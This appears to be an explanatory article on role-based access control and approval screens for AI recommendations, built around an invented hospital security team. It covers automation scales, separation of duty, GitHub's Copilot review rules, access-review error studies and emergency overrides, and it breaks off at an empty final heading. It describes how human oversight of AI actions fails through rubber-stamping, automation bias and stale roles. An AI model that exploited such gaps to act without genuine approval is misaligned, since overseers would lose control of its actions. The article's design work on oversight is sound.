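# Role-based access control and approval interfaces for AI-generated recommendations

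## From an AI recommendation to an approved action

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a way to manage who may do what in a computer system. An organisation attaches permissions to roles, such as "security analyst" or "ward nurse", and people get the permissions by holding the role. A permission is the right to perform one operation, such as viewing or approving, on one class of objects. An approval interface is the screen on which someone with the required permission accepts or refuses a pending request. Organisations used both long before modern AI, for example to control payments and changes to software. They now also use them to ensure that a person approves an action proposed by an AI system before it happens.

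This arrangement is common in four settings. In security operations, a system proposes to block an attack and a member of the security team approves it. In software development, an AI coding agent prepares a command or code change, and a developer approves it before it takes effect. In medicine, a system drafts a reply to a patient's message and a clinician decides whether to send it. In public administration, a system proposes an outcome for a benefit claim or a permit, and an official decides the case.

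Organisations have a person approve AI recommendations because AI systems make mistakes, some of them serious or irreversible. But the person may not catch those mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) states that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight".

### Recommendations, alerts and automatic actions

A recommendation is an action that an AI system has proposed but nobody has yet carried out, such as "Isolate this computer from the network." An alert, such as "This computer is contacting an unfamiliar server," points to a possible problem without proposing an action. Someone who receives a recommendation only has to judge it rather than work out a response, which is quicker but also makes it easier to accept a bad action. Many products turn alerts into recommendations. In Microsoft's email security software, for example,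 an alert triggers an automated investigation that determines how far a threat has spread and then recommends a response.

The other neighbouring case is an action that the AI takes alone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not legally binding, sort the outputs of AI systems into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. One of their examples of a recommendation is a recruitment system's suggestion to hire a candidate, whom people will then evaluate. Under the guidelines, if an organisation applies such recommendations automatically, "they become decisions". The same output from the same model can therefore be a recommendation in one organisation and a decision in another, depending on whether a person reviews it before it takes effect.

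At the approval step, a recommended action waits until someone with permission approves or rejects it. An operator is anyone who works with the system's recommendations as part of a job, whether or not they may approve them. An approver is an operator who has permission to approve or reject a particular recommendation, so the same employee can be an approver for one recommendation but not for the next.

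### A hospital's security team

The example throughout is an invented hospital whose security team uses an AI system to monitor computers and mailboxes. The system can propose isolating a computer, which cuts it off from the network so that an intruder cannot use it to reach other machines. It can also propose deleting suspicious emails from staff mailboxes. Four people work with the system.

| Role | Main work | May approve |
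|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Investigates recommendations and adds notes | Nothing |
| Device approver | Decides on actions that affect computers | Isolating a computer |
| Email approver | Decides on actions that affect mailboxes | Deleting emails |
| Auditor | Checks past decisions | Nothing |

The hospital can cause harm by acting on a false alarm or by failing to act on a real threat. If it isolates a healthy computer, a ward may lose access to its patient records, and an email it deletes may turn out to be a genuine referral. Leaving an infected computer connected may let the intruder reach the rest of the network.

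Microsoft's *The Action center* describes a real product with a similar layout. One page lists pending actions on devices, email and user identities for staff to approve or reject. The permissions they need depend on the type of action. Either of two roles is enough for device actions, while email actions require two roles together, one of them a right to search for and purge messages.

### The path from proposal to record

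Suppose a nurse opens an email attachment and the ward's computer starts contacting an unfamiliar server. The AI proposes isolating the computer and deleting the sixty copies of the email that reached other staff. This recommendation may already be wrong, either because the attachment is harmless or because the AI has identified a real threat but chosen the wrong remedy.

Next, a rule determines whether the recommended action runs automatically or goes to a person for approval. Sending it to a person is called escalation. In the hospital, a virus scan runs without approval, while isolation and deletion always require it. Similarly, Microsoft's email product requires the security team's approval to remove messages from mailboxes or turn off forwarding to outside addresses. A rule that is too loose can let a harmful action run without review, while one that is too strict fills the queue with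 trivial requests. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where automated decisions pose a high risk to people, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere.

If the rule requires human approval, roles determine who can give it. The device isolation goes to the device approver, and the email deletion goes to the email approver. This stage fails if nobody on the night shift holds the role, or if the person who holds it does not understand the ward's equipment. It can also fail if too many people have broad approval rights. In Microsoft's product, anyone with the Global Administrator role can approve or reject every pending action, and Microsoft advises customers to limit how many people hold it.

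The approver then opens a screen with the evidence: which server the computer contacted, when, and why the AI considers this suspicious. The screen may leave out a fact that would have changed the approver's decision, such as that this computer is the only one on the ward that can open medication records. Too much evidence can be just as bad. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal, produce plans, reasoning and records of the tools they used faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

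In the Microsoft products, staff then approve the action, which starts it, or reject it, which prevents it. They can also select several actions of the same type and deal with them together. Judging whether to approve an action can be hard. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an approver who oversees an AI agent properly has to assess each decision as an expert in the task, anticipate unintended results, and keep track of the agent's goals, its plan and what it has already done. The device approver may approve a mistaken isolation, reject a correct one, or not answer. An intruder can keep working while the request waits, and Microsoft urges customers to deal with pending actions as soon as possible so that investigations can finish.

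An approved action may run too late, after the situation has changed, or affect the wrong machine. Overlapping investigations can also produce the same request twice. Microsoft's software does not process the duplicate if someone has approved action on the same group of emails within the past hour. Some actions can be reversed. For example, staff can reconnect an isolated computer, but the ward will still have gone an hour without its records.

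Finally, the system keeps a record for the auditor. Microsoft's version lists both the actions that staff approved and those that ran automatically, with a column showing where each action came from. However, if a record shows that the device approver clicked "approve" at 23:14 but doesn't show what was on the screen, the auditor cannot tell whether the approver missed something or was never shown it.

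The stages depend on one another. An approver can catch a wrong proposal only if the rule sent it to a person, the roles picked someone able to judge it, and the screen showed the fact that gives the error away. Even then the approver may let it through, and three terms describe how this happens:

- Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate.
- Rubber-stamping is approving without an examination that could have led to a rejection.
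- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence.

The terms overlap, but they are not interchangeable. A rested approver looking at the first request of the day can still show automation bias.

### Approval among the degrees of automation

Engineers were thinking about machines that wait for permission long before there were AI agents. The best-known early scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Their scale has ten levels, running from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, an article about pilots and air traffic controllers, gave a later version with nine. Applied to the hospital, the nine levels look like this:

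| Level | What the computer does about a suspicious machine |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; staff do all the work |
| 2 | Suggests many possible responses |
| 3 | Ranks the possible responses |
| 4 | Recommends one response, which staff carry out |
| 5 | Recommends isolation and carries it out if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives staff a limited time to veto the isolation, then carries it out |
| 7 | Isolates the machine and always informs staff |
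| 8 | Isolates the machine and informs staff only if they ask |
| 9 | Isolates the machine and takes no account of staff |

The approval step belongs at level 5. At both level 5 and level 6, a person sees the proposed action and can stop it. If nobody responds, the ward's computer stays connected at level 5 until someone answers, but at level 6 it goes offline when the time runs out. A hospital with no device approver on duty at night might therefore prefer level 6 for some computers, even though this would isolate some healthy ones.

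Sheridan saw keeping people "in the loop" as a question of which level of automation to use, rather than a yes-or-no choice. He also worried about designs that call on a person only when trouble arises. An air traffic controller who gets a warning has to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide, and communicate the decision, and may not have time for all of it. An approver interrupted by a request during other work is in much the same position.

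*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a newer scale specifically for AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each of its five levels after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an "operator" who directs the work while the agent helps on demand. This is a narrower meaning than this topic otherwise needs, where an operator is anyone who works with recommendations. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, and both sides plan and carry out tasks. At level 3 the agent leads, and the user is a consultant it asks for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, and at level 5 an observer who can watch the agent and switch it off but cannot otherwise steer it.

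A level 4 agent works alone until it hits a problem it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or reaches a consequential action that needs approval. Feng and colleagues illustrate the change from level 3 with an agent writing a research report. At level 3, the agent may ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it has already picked a format and asks the user to confirm or refuse it.

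Even at level 1, the bottom of this scale, an agent that suggests an action unprompted needs the user's approval before carrying it out. A system's autonomy therefore depends on how much it does between approval requests, not on whether it has an approval button. The hospital's AI investigates on its own and stops only before isolating a computer or deleting emails, which puts it closest to level 4.

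That placement is slightly awkward for the hospital, because Feng and colleagues consider level 4 ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, and isolating a ward's computer is not low-stakes. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise. They leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". They argue that an agent that needs only a user's simple approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn it by itself. By the same reasoning, if the hospital's device approver accepts everything, the AI is in practice isolating computers by itself.

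The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts the AI agents that organisations build for themselves into risk tiers, already uses the five levels and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. Mitchell and colleagues object that formal descriptions of the user's changing role miss the mental demands that each change brings. Their objection is fair, because a label such as "approver" describes what a person may do but not whether they have the time, knowledge and attention to do it.

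Both scales also treat the humans involved as a single party. For Feng and colleagues, the user is whoever made the original request, which suits a developer working with a coding agent. In the hospital, nobody requested the isolation, and the person who may approve it has no authority over the emails that carried the same attack. The hospital has to decide separately how much the AI may do alone and who may approve each action.

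## How roles decide who sees and who may approve

With RBAC, an administrator decides once what a device approver may do, and then only adds people to the role or removes them. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) set out the formal version that much of the later work builds on.

### The formal model

The basic model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. A session is a stretch of work during which one user has switched on some or all of their roles. Two relations link the sets:

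- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, is a list of (user, role) pairs that records who holds which role.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, is a list of (permission, role) pairs that records what each role allows.

A user can hold many roles and a role can have many users. In the same way, a role can carry many permissions and several roles can share one. Each session s belongs to a single user, and its active roles, roles(s), must be roles that UA gives that user. The permissions in the session are the union of the permissions of its active roles:

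permissions(s) = ⋃ { p | (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every r in roles(s)

A user may do something if at least one active role allows it. Permissions in this model only allow things, so activating another role can add to what a user may do but never reduce it. Sandhu and colleagues handle prohibitions separately, as constraints on which assignments an organisation will accept.

The 1996 model does not specify what a permission consists of. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, a 2001 draft by Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, defines permissions in terms of operations and objects. The draft is linked to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

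RBAC does not control the order of events. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a purchase requisition, which requires several steps before anyone can issue an order. They consider such sequences outside the scope of RBAC, although other controls can build on it. Approval is also part of a sequence, so roles can determine who may approve the isolation of a computer, but separate software has to block the isolation until that person decides.

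### The hospital's permissions as sets

The hospital's AI makes two classes of recommendation: "device" (isolate a computer) and "email" (delete messages). Staff can perform three operations on each class. They can view pending recommendations, approve or reject them ("approve" for short), and audit the record of past decisions. This gives six possible permissions, each a pair such as (approve, device). Suppose that Anna, David, Emma and Oscar hold one role each:

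| Role | Holder | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Anna | (view, device), (view, email) |
| Device approver | David | (view, device), (approve, device) |
| Email approver | Emma | (view, email), (approve, email) |
| Auditor | Oscar | (audit, device), (audit, email) |

When the infected attachment arrives, Anna sees the recommendations to isolate the computer and delete the email, but she cannot approve either. David can approve the isolation, and Emma can approve the deletion. David cannot open the email recommendation, even though the attachment may explain the computer's behavior. Oscar sees nothing until David and Emma have decided.

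Now suppose Emma is ill and David covers for her. An administrator adds the pair (David, email approver) to UA. If David activates both roles, his permissions are:

{(view, device), (approve, device)} ∪ {(view, email), (approve, email)}

He can now see and approve everything. If he activates only the device role, he has no access to the email queue. One purpose of sessions is to let someone with a powerful role leave it switched off until a task requires it.

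If Oscar covered for Emma instead, the union rule would let him approve deletions and later audit his own decisions. To prevent this, the hospital needs a separation-of-duty constraint, which stops one person from carrying out every step of a sensitive task.

The basic model also doesn't link approving to viewing. An administrator could create a role that has only (approve, email), and its holder could accept deletions of emails they can't open. Sandhu and colleagues describe a constraint that would help, under which a role can receive one permission only if it already has another. On many systems, for instance, reading a file also requires permission to read its folder. The hospital could likewise require a role to have (view, email) before it receives (approve, email).

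### Senior roles inherit approval rights

Many organisations arrange roles in a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles below it. In a medical example from Sandhu and colleagues, a physician inherits the permissions of a health-care provider, and a primary-care physician inherits the permissions of both. Administrators therefore don't have to enter the same permissions repeatedly. Formally, the hierarchy is a partial order on the set of roles R, and a session has the permissions of its active roles and of every role junior to them.

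Suppose the hospital creates a security manager role and places it above both approver roles, because the manager supervises David and Emma. The manager then inherits two viewing permissions and two approval permissions, (approve, device) and (approve, email). The manager probably needs the viewing permissions to supervise the work, but gets the approval permissions only because the role hierarchy copies the chain of command. The manager may not have used a ward computer for years. Moffett (1998) found that such inheritance can conflict with principles large organisations use to control their staff, including separation of duties and supervision. In the hospital, the manager who is supposed to check David's decisions could also make them.

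Sandhu and colleagues avoid this with what they call a private role. Their example is a team of test engineers who don't want their supervisor to access unfinished work. The hospital could split David's role in two. A "device staff" role would hold (view, device) and sit below the manager. A private "device approver" role, which the manager does not inherit, would hold (approve, device) and inherit (view, device) from "device staff". If the hospital did the same for email, the manager's permissions would shrink to {(view, device), (view, email)}. Some systems instead block the inheritance of particular permissions. Sandhu and colleagues prefer private roles because, with blocking, the hierarchy no longer shows accurately who has which permissions.

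It is also not obvious what inheritance means. The 2001 proposal led to a US national standard in 2004, and Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, found that the standard allowed three readings:

- Everyone who holds the senior role also counts as a holder of the junior role.
- The senior role receives the junior role's permissions.
- Activating the senior role also activates the junior one.

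The choice affects who appears to be an approver. If the hospital's software uses only the second reading, the manager may approve isolations but doesn't count as a device approver. An auditor who asks for a list of device approvers would see David's name but not the manager's.

### Viewing and approving in two Microsoft products

Entra is Microsoft's service for managing identities and sign-ins. Its Conditional Access Optimization Agent looks for users and applications that an organisation's sign-in policies do not cover, and suggests changes such as requiring a second proof of identity. Microsoft separates viewing these suggestions from acting on them:

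| Entra role | View suggestions | Act on suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Security Reader | Yes | No |
| Global Reader | Yes | No |
| Conditional Access Administrator | Yes | Yes |
| Security Administrator | Yes | Yes |

The agent changes an existing policy only if an administrator explicitly approves the suggestion. It can create new policies by itself, but only in "report-only" mode, which logs what a policy would have done without enforcing it. The two reader roles match Anna's position in the hospital.

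The table does not separate suggestions by type, so an administrator who may approve merging two overlapping policies may also approve a new restriction on sign-ins. The two changes carry different risks. Microsoft warns that a policy with no exceptions may lock people out.

The Action center in Microsoft's Defender security software does divide actions by class. Microsoft lists these requirements:

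| Action to approve | Roles required |
|---|---|
| Action on a device | Security Administrator **or** Active remediation actions |
| Action on email | Security Administrator **and** Search and Purge |

Ordinary RBAC handles the "or" in the first row by giving both roles the same permission. The "and" in the second row needs an extra step, because under the union rule one role with the permission is enough. One way is to split email approval into two permissions, give one to each role, and require both permissions.

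The hospital could only partly reproduce its own division of labour with these roles. If David held Active remediation actions, he could approve only device actions. Emma would need Security Administrator plus Search and Purge to approve email deletions, but Security Administrator alone is enough to approve device actions, so she would also receive David's approval rights.

In *Can't find correct RBAC permissions to approve AIR actions*, a thread on Microsoft's user forum, RSKadish (2024) wanted to stop colleagues from using the Security Administrator role for small jobs such as releasing emails. RSKadish built a custom role with the narrower permissions that Microsoft's documentation listed for approving actions, but people with that role still could not approve or reject anything. Another user replied that the narrower permissions work only after an organisation switches its email product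 to a newer permission system, and that the built-in roles then stop working as expected. RSKadish eventually suspected a fault that Microsoft had been tracking for more than a year, because approval worked only some of the time.

This single thread doesn't show how common the problem is, but research and the standard itself suggest reasons to expect such difficulties. In *Real life challenges in access-control management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed thirteen administrators and found that the people who make access policy are distinct from those who implement it. In the hospital, the head of security might decide that the email team approves deletions, and someone in IT would then have to find the permission that allows this. The software may not help much. Sandhu and colleagues argue that finding out what a role allows should be about as easy as finding out who holds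 it. But Ferraiolo and colleagues left the ability to look up a role's permissions out of their minimum requirements, because many well-accepted products did not offer it.

### Authority to approve and competence to judge

Sandhu and colleagues write that a role can represent competence (a pharmacist can do certain tasks), authority (a project supervisor is in charge of a project) or a duty that rotates among staff (tonight's shift manager). They illustrate the difference between competence and authority with Jane Doe, who may be competent to head several departments but is assigned to head only one.

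The reverse case, authority without competence, matters more for approval. In the formal model, David is a device approver because an administrator added the pair (David, device approver) to UA. The model sets no condition on what David knows. Sandhu and colleagues note that assigning people to roles usually takes less technical skill than deciding what each role may do, so whoever added David may have known little about what judging an isolation involves.

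An organisation can build some evidence of competence into its roles. Sandhu and colleagues describe prerequisite roles, where a person can receive role A only if they already hold role B. The hospital could create a role called "trained on ward equipment" and require it for every device approver. This would be worth doing, but the prerequisite role needs a reliable basis, such as an examination that people have to repeat. If a line manager can grant it by ticking a box, it is no better evidence of competence than the approver role.

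Even a well-trained approver may be able to judge only some of the recommendations they have permission to approve. David may know what happens when an office laptop goes offline but not when a computer in intensive care does. The hospital could divide "device" into laptops, ward computers and medical equipment, with a separate approver for each. This would match each approver's authority more closely to their knowledge, but the hospital would have to define and staff more roles, including at night.

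A role shows that the organisation has authorised someone to decide, but it does not show that they can judge the recommendation. The EU's AI Act also makes competence and authority separate requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems.

### How role assignments go out of date

One attraction of RBAC is that it should make job changes simple. Ferraiolo and colleagues describe an administrator who gives the employee the new role and removes the old one, instead of changing each permission individually. In practice, adding the new role is more urgent, because the employee cannot work without it and will complain. If the old role stays in place, the employee may not notice, and nobody else has an immediate reason to remove it. As a result, long-serving staff collect permissions that they never give back, as ADMIN Magazine's *Identity Governance regulates access control in Azure AD*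 describes.

If David moves to the purchasing department and keeps his old role, he can still approve isolations a year later, when he no longer knows which computers the wards depend on. The hospital may also believe it has two device approvers when only one is watching the queue.

People can also keep permissions after a temporary arrangement ends. Li and colleagues give the example of a company that places its engineers above its quality testers in the role hierarchy before a product release, so that engineers can help with testing. The company's architects, who rank above engineers, inherit testing rights as well. When the company removes the link after the release, one option under the standard takes those rights from the engineers but leaves them with the architects. The other option can delete links that the company set up earlier and wanted to keep. Li and colleagues recommend storing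 the links that administrators added separately from those that follow from them.

Such leftovers are hard to find because a large company can have so many roles that nobody can know them all and what they allow. Kern (2026), a dissertation on the quality of access rules, includes data from several large companies. A maker of pharmaceutical technology had 13,801 roles for 35,559 digital identities, and a financial company had 2,385 roles for 7,344 users. A role can have more than the three or so members these figures suggest, since one person can hold many roles.

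At the first company, the researchers used records of past changes to find patterns, such as a role that people normally gain or lose when they change departments. They found 1,157 current role assignments that contradicted the strongest patterns. Company experts reviewed a selection and confirmed that it included likely cases of excess access. Checking all of them would have taken too much work, so the true number of errors is unknown.

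Li and colleagues also point out that excessive permissions are harder to notice when a person has built them up through several roles than when a single role grants them all. Six modest roles can each look reasonable when inspected separately, even though together they give the person too many permissions.

### What happens when people review access lists

The usual remedy is an access review, in which managers or system owners periodically check who has access to what and decide which entries to keep. Some do this because the law requires it. Like a person approving AI recommendations, the reviewer faces a long queue of proposals to accept or reject, and accepting is nearly always easier.

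Strutsovski (2026), in *IAM Access Review Automation*, describes running access reviews for three years at the technology company Life360 to meet US rules on corporate financial reporting. Managers typically received a spreadsheet and approved their rows, "usually without reading them carefully", because they had other work and a deadline the next day. This is one person's experience, but interviews with practitioners point to similar pressures. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) identified the main challenges as the scale, technical complexity and frequency of reviews, along with human error and exceptional cases.

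The best data on actual decisions come from a 2021 study by Groll and colleagues, which Kern reprints. It covers one quarterly review at a large European telecommunications company, in which 855 reviewers had to decide on 71,464 permissions, an average of about 84 each.

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

Reviewers may approve most permissions because most are correct, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. To look for mistakes, the researchers statistically modeled each reviewer's past decisions and used the models to predict how other reviewers would have decided the same case. Within one large application, they flagged 33 "keep" decisions as suspicious, and experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. The researchers had set the method to flag only a few clear cases, so there were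 at least 30 errors, but the overall error rate remains largely unknown.

Some of the errors involved two employees who had left the company. Their manager knew this and removed the permissions on the manager's own list. A system administrator had the authority to decide on another list and presumably understood the system, but had not heard that the employees had left and kept their permissions. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

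Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten experts what share of access in medium and large organisations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. At that rate, about 16,300 of the permissions under review at the telecommunications company would have been excessive, and the 887 removals would have caught at most one in eighteen of them. The comparison is rough because it applies a general estimate by ten people to one company. But even if the estimate were four times too high, reviewers would have missed most of the excessive permissions.

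Reviewers do better when they have the information they need. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 participants, mostly students, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department and 160 permissions to review. Half of the permissions were excessive, and participants could work out which from the description. After the review, 21.6% of the remaining permissions were excessive. Participants still leaned towards acceptance, keeping 56.1% of the permissions when they should have kept 50%. The reviewers at the telecommunications company had no such description, and excessive permissions were presumably much rarer in their lists.

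The experiment also tested whether a preselected answer changes what people decide:

| Preselected answer | Permissions kept | Excessive share of those kept | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

Preselecting "reject" made participants remove more permissions, including more that people needed, and the remaining list was no cleaner. Preselecting either answer saved time. One participant accepted everything and another rejected everything, each following the preselected answer.

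Other changes to the screen have had mixed results. Jaferian and colleagues designed an interface based on the context a reviewer needs, including each user's job and access history. In a study with 340 participants, reviewers were more efficient with it than with two commercial systems in five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another. SecurityWeek describes organisations that switch off the "select all" button to slow down rubber-stamping, and questions whether business managers can be expected to understand the risks of the access they certify. One expert whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed had required reviewers to write a note for each permission, and one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

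AI now also makes recommendations in access reviews. Microsoft's Access Review Agent gathers information about each case, recommends a decision with a justification, and lets the reviewer respond in a chat. Microsoft states that the final decision uses the reviewer's identity. The agent could supply facts that reviewers often lack, such as that an employee has left, but it also gives them one more recommendation they can accept without checking. If the agent wrongly recommends that David keep his device approver role after his move to purchasing, and his new manager agrees without checking, David can still approve the isolation of ward computers.

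## Keeping the requester, the AI and the approver separate

A role table can allow David to approve the isolation of computers, but it cannot prevent him from approving an isolation he requested himself, because that depends on what happened earlier in the same case. Sandhu and colleagues left such sequences of steps to controls that an organisation builds on top of RBAC. AI makes these controls more important, because one person can now request an action, have the AI prepare it, and approve the result without a second person looking at it.

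### Static and dynamic separation of duty

According to Ferraiolo and colleagues, separation of duty is meant to ensure that fraud and major errors cannot happen unless several people collude. They note that organisations make collusion less likely by assigning the steps of a task to people with different skills or opposing interests. Their proposed standard includes both static and dynamic separation of duty.

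Static separation of duty restricts which roles a person may hold. An administrator picks a set of roles, rs, and a number n of at least 2. Nobody may then hold n or more roles from that set:

for every t ⊆ rs with |t| ≥ n: ⋂ assigned_users(r), taken over every r in t, = ∅

If the hospital adopts the constraint ({email approver, auditor}, 2), the software will block Oscar from becoming an email approver while Emma is ill. A higher n loosens the rule. For example, Ferraiolo and colleagues mention an organisation with four purchasing roles where nobody may hold three of them.

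In a role hierarchy, the constraint must also cover inherited roles. If a security manager inherits the email approver role, for example, they cannot also be an auditor. No one could hold a senior role that inherited both the email approver and auditor roles.

Dynamic separation of duty lets a person hold conflicting roles but not use them at the same time. It also uses a pair (rs, n), but limits how many roles from the set rs a user can have active at once. This suits a small team, where David may have to be a device approver on some days and an auditor on others. However, it doesn't stop him from approving an isolation at two o'clock, switching roles, and auditing his own decision at three.

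To prevent this, the software has to check each case individually. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) describes "history-dependent" authorisations, under which a user whose role allows a step may still be barred from it in a particular case because of who performed the other steps. The hospital could write such a rule as (request, approve, ≠), which means different people must perform the two steps. David could then approve isolations that Anna requested, but not his own. The opposite rule, binding of duty, requires the same person to perform two steps. For example, the analyst who requested an isolation might also have to confirm that the computer is clean.

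### GitHub's rule for code that Copilot writes

Developers use GitHub to store code and review each other's work. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the main code. A repository, which holds one project's code, can require a set number of approvals before a merge. GitHub's AI coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, can write a change and open the pull request itself.

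On GitHub, someone who asks Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but that approval does not count toward the required number, so another person must approve it too. During an earlier public preview, the requester could not approve it at all, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*. Copilot cloud agent cannot approve or merge a pull request.

When a developer writes code, the author and the approver are two different people, but when Copilot writes it, GitHub records Copilot as the author and the requester as co-author. A rule that stopped only the author from approving would let the requester approve the change, so one person could take it from idea to the main codebase.

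This would let a dishonest employee act alone, but honest mistakes are probably more common. Suppose Priya, a developer at the hospital, asks Copilot to update the list of computers that the AI may isolate without approval. She wants to add unused machines, which she defines as those nobody has signed in to for thirty days. Copilot writes code that uses this definition, and the tests pass. But nobody ever signs in to the computer that monitors the vaccine fridges, so it counts as unused. Priya would check the code against her own definition and find it correct, while a colleague who knew the wards might question the definition.

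The rule works only if the repository requires approvals. Otherwise, Priya can review and merge the change alone. GitHub's wording also refers to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, but a reviewer can later ask Copilot for revisions, and GitHub then marks that reviewer as a co-author of the revision. The reviewer is then judging code they helped specify, so a team that wants strict separation should bring in a third person.

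GitHub has a second approval step for automated jobs such as tests, which may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, these jobs do not run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access to the repository approves them. The requester can give this approval, because only people with write access can give Copilot work. Administrators can turn this step off. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for approval delays the test results.

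### Whether the people on duty can finish the job

Rules about who may perform each step of a task can together make the task impossible to complete. Researchers studied this problem in workflow systems, which guide business processes through a series of steps. In *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (1999), Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri describe organisations with thousands of users and tens of thousands of cases in progress. They developed a language for writing constraints on who performs each step, and algorithms for assigning people without breaking those constraints. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (2021) includes a typical example, in which one employee signs the receipt when goods arrive and a different one must countersign it.

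The formal question is the workflow satisfiability problem. It starts from a set of steps S, a set of users U, a list A of who may perform each step, and a set of constraints C. A plan π assigns one user to every step, and it is valid if:

- π(s) may perform s, according to A, for every step s
- the plan satisfies every constraint in C

The problem is to determine whether a valid plan exists. *Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability* (2013) credits Crampton with the original definition, which also accounted for the order of the steps.

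Suppose the hospital decides that isolating a computer in intensive care takes a request and two approvals, all from different people:

C = {(request, approval 1, ≠), (request, approval 2, ≠), (approval 1, approval 2, ≠)}

Anyone on the security team may make the request, but only device approvers may approve it. One night, Anna and David are on duty. There are three steps and each needs a different person, so no valid plan exists, whatever roles the two of them hold. Adding a third person may not be enough:

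| On duty | Device approvers among them | Can they isolate the computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, David | David | No, they are one person short |
| Anna, David, Emma | David | No, Emma may approve only email deletions |
| Anna, David, Farah | David, Farah | Yes, if Anna makes the request |

In the last row, if David notices the problem first and makes the request himself, he can no longer approve it, which leaves only Farah when two approvers are needed. The software should check for this before it accepts David's request, and suggest that Anna make it instead.

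The hospital also has to plan for absences. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) covers the related question of whether a task can still go ahead when some users are missing. If Grace, another device approver, joins the three people in the last row, the team can cope with any one absence. If Anna is away, for example, David can make the request and leave the approvals to Farah and Grace. But if the hospital allowed only analysts to make requests, Anna's absence would block every isolation in intensive care.

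Wang and Li, in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, even if the only constraints require different people for certain pairs of steps, so no known method is fast in every large case. With n people and k steps, there are up to n^k possible plans, which is 1,000 for ten people and three steps but 10^20 for twenty steps. Wang and Li also showed that, with only "same person" and "different person" constraints, the difficulty comes mainly from the number of steps. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) notes that this number is usually small. A computer can therefore check an ordinary approval rule against a staff rota almost instantly, so a hospital should be able to find any gap before the shift starts.

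### Delegation, emergencies and limits

An approver can fill a gap in the rota by delegating their permission to someone else for a limited time. The software should check the delegate against the same constraints as any other approver. If David delegates his role to Anna for the night, she still should not approve isolations she requested.

Separation is harder to ensure if David requests an isolation and delegates the approval to a junior colleague. The software records two different people, but the colleague may feel unable to refuse. Wang and Li propose a model that considers relationships between users as well as their roles, so that an organisation can keep two people with a conflict of interest from performing two steps of the same case. The hospital could use it to stop people from approving requests by their own manager or by whoever delegated the role to them. Such rules make the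 satisfiability problem harder, and Wang and Li showed that a small number of steps no longer guarantees a fast answer. The rules also exclude more people, which may leave a small night team with too few eligible approvers.

Some organisations allow an emergency override, often called "break glass" after the cover on a fire alarm. A person can take an action they normally could not take alone, but they must give a reason and justify it later. David could isolate the intensive care computer with only his own approval, and Farah would review the decision in the morning. This works better for reversible actions, because Farah can have the computer reconnected but may be too late to recover a deleted referral.

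Overrides can become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital records system that let staff bypass the normal access rules by giving a reason. Staff used the bypass too often for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and many of the reasons so uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was not feasible. A hospital that introduces an override should therefore count how often staff use it. If David needs it every week, the hospital should change the rota or the rule.

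Organisations can also limit what an approver may approve alone. In attribute-based access control, the decision depends on facts about the person, the object or the situation, as well as on roles. For example, the hospital might let an email approver act alone on up to 100 messages:

allow if (approve, email) ∈ permissions(s) and number of messages ≤ 100

Emma could then approve the deletion of the sixty infected emails by herself, but a deletion from every mailbox in the hospital would need a second approver. The alternative within RBAC is to create a separate role for each size of deletion, which would add to the lists of roles that organisations already struggle to review.

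The limit should count messages per attack rather than per batch. Otherwise, if the AI handles one attack in three batches of sixty, each batch falls under the limit even though Emma approves 180 deletions altogether.

### Whose permissions the AI uses

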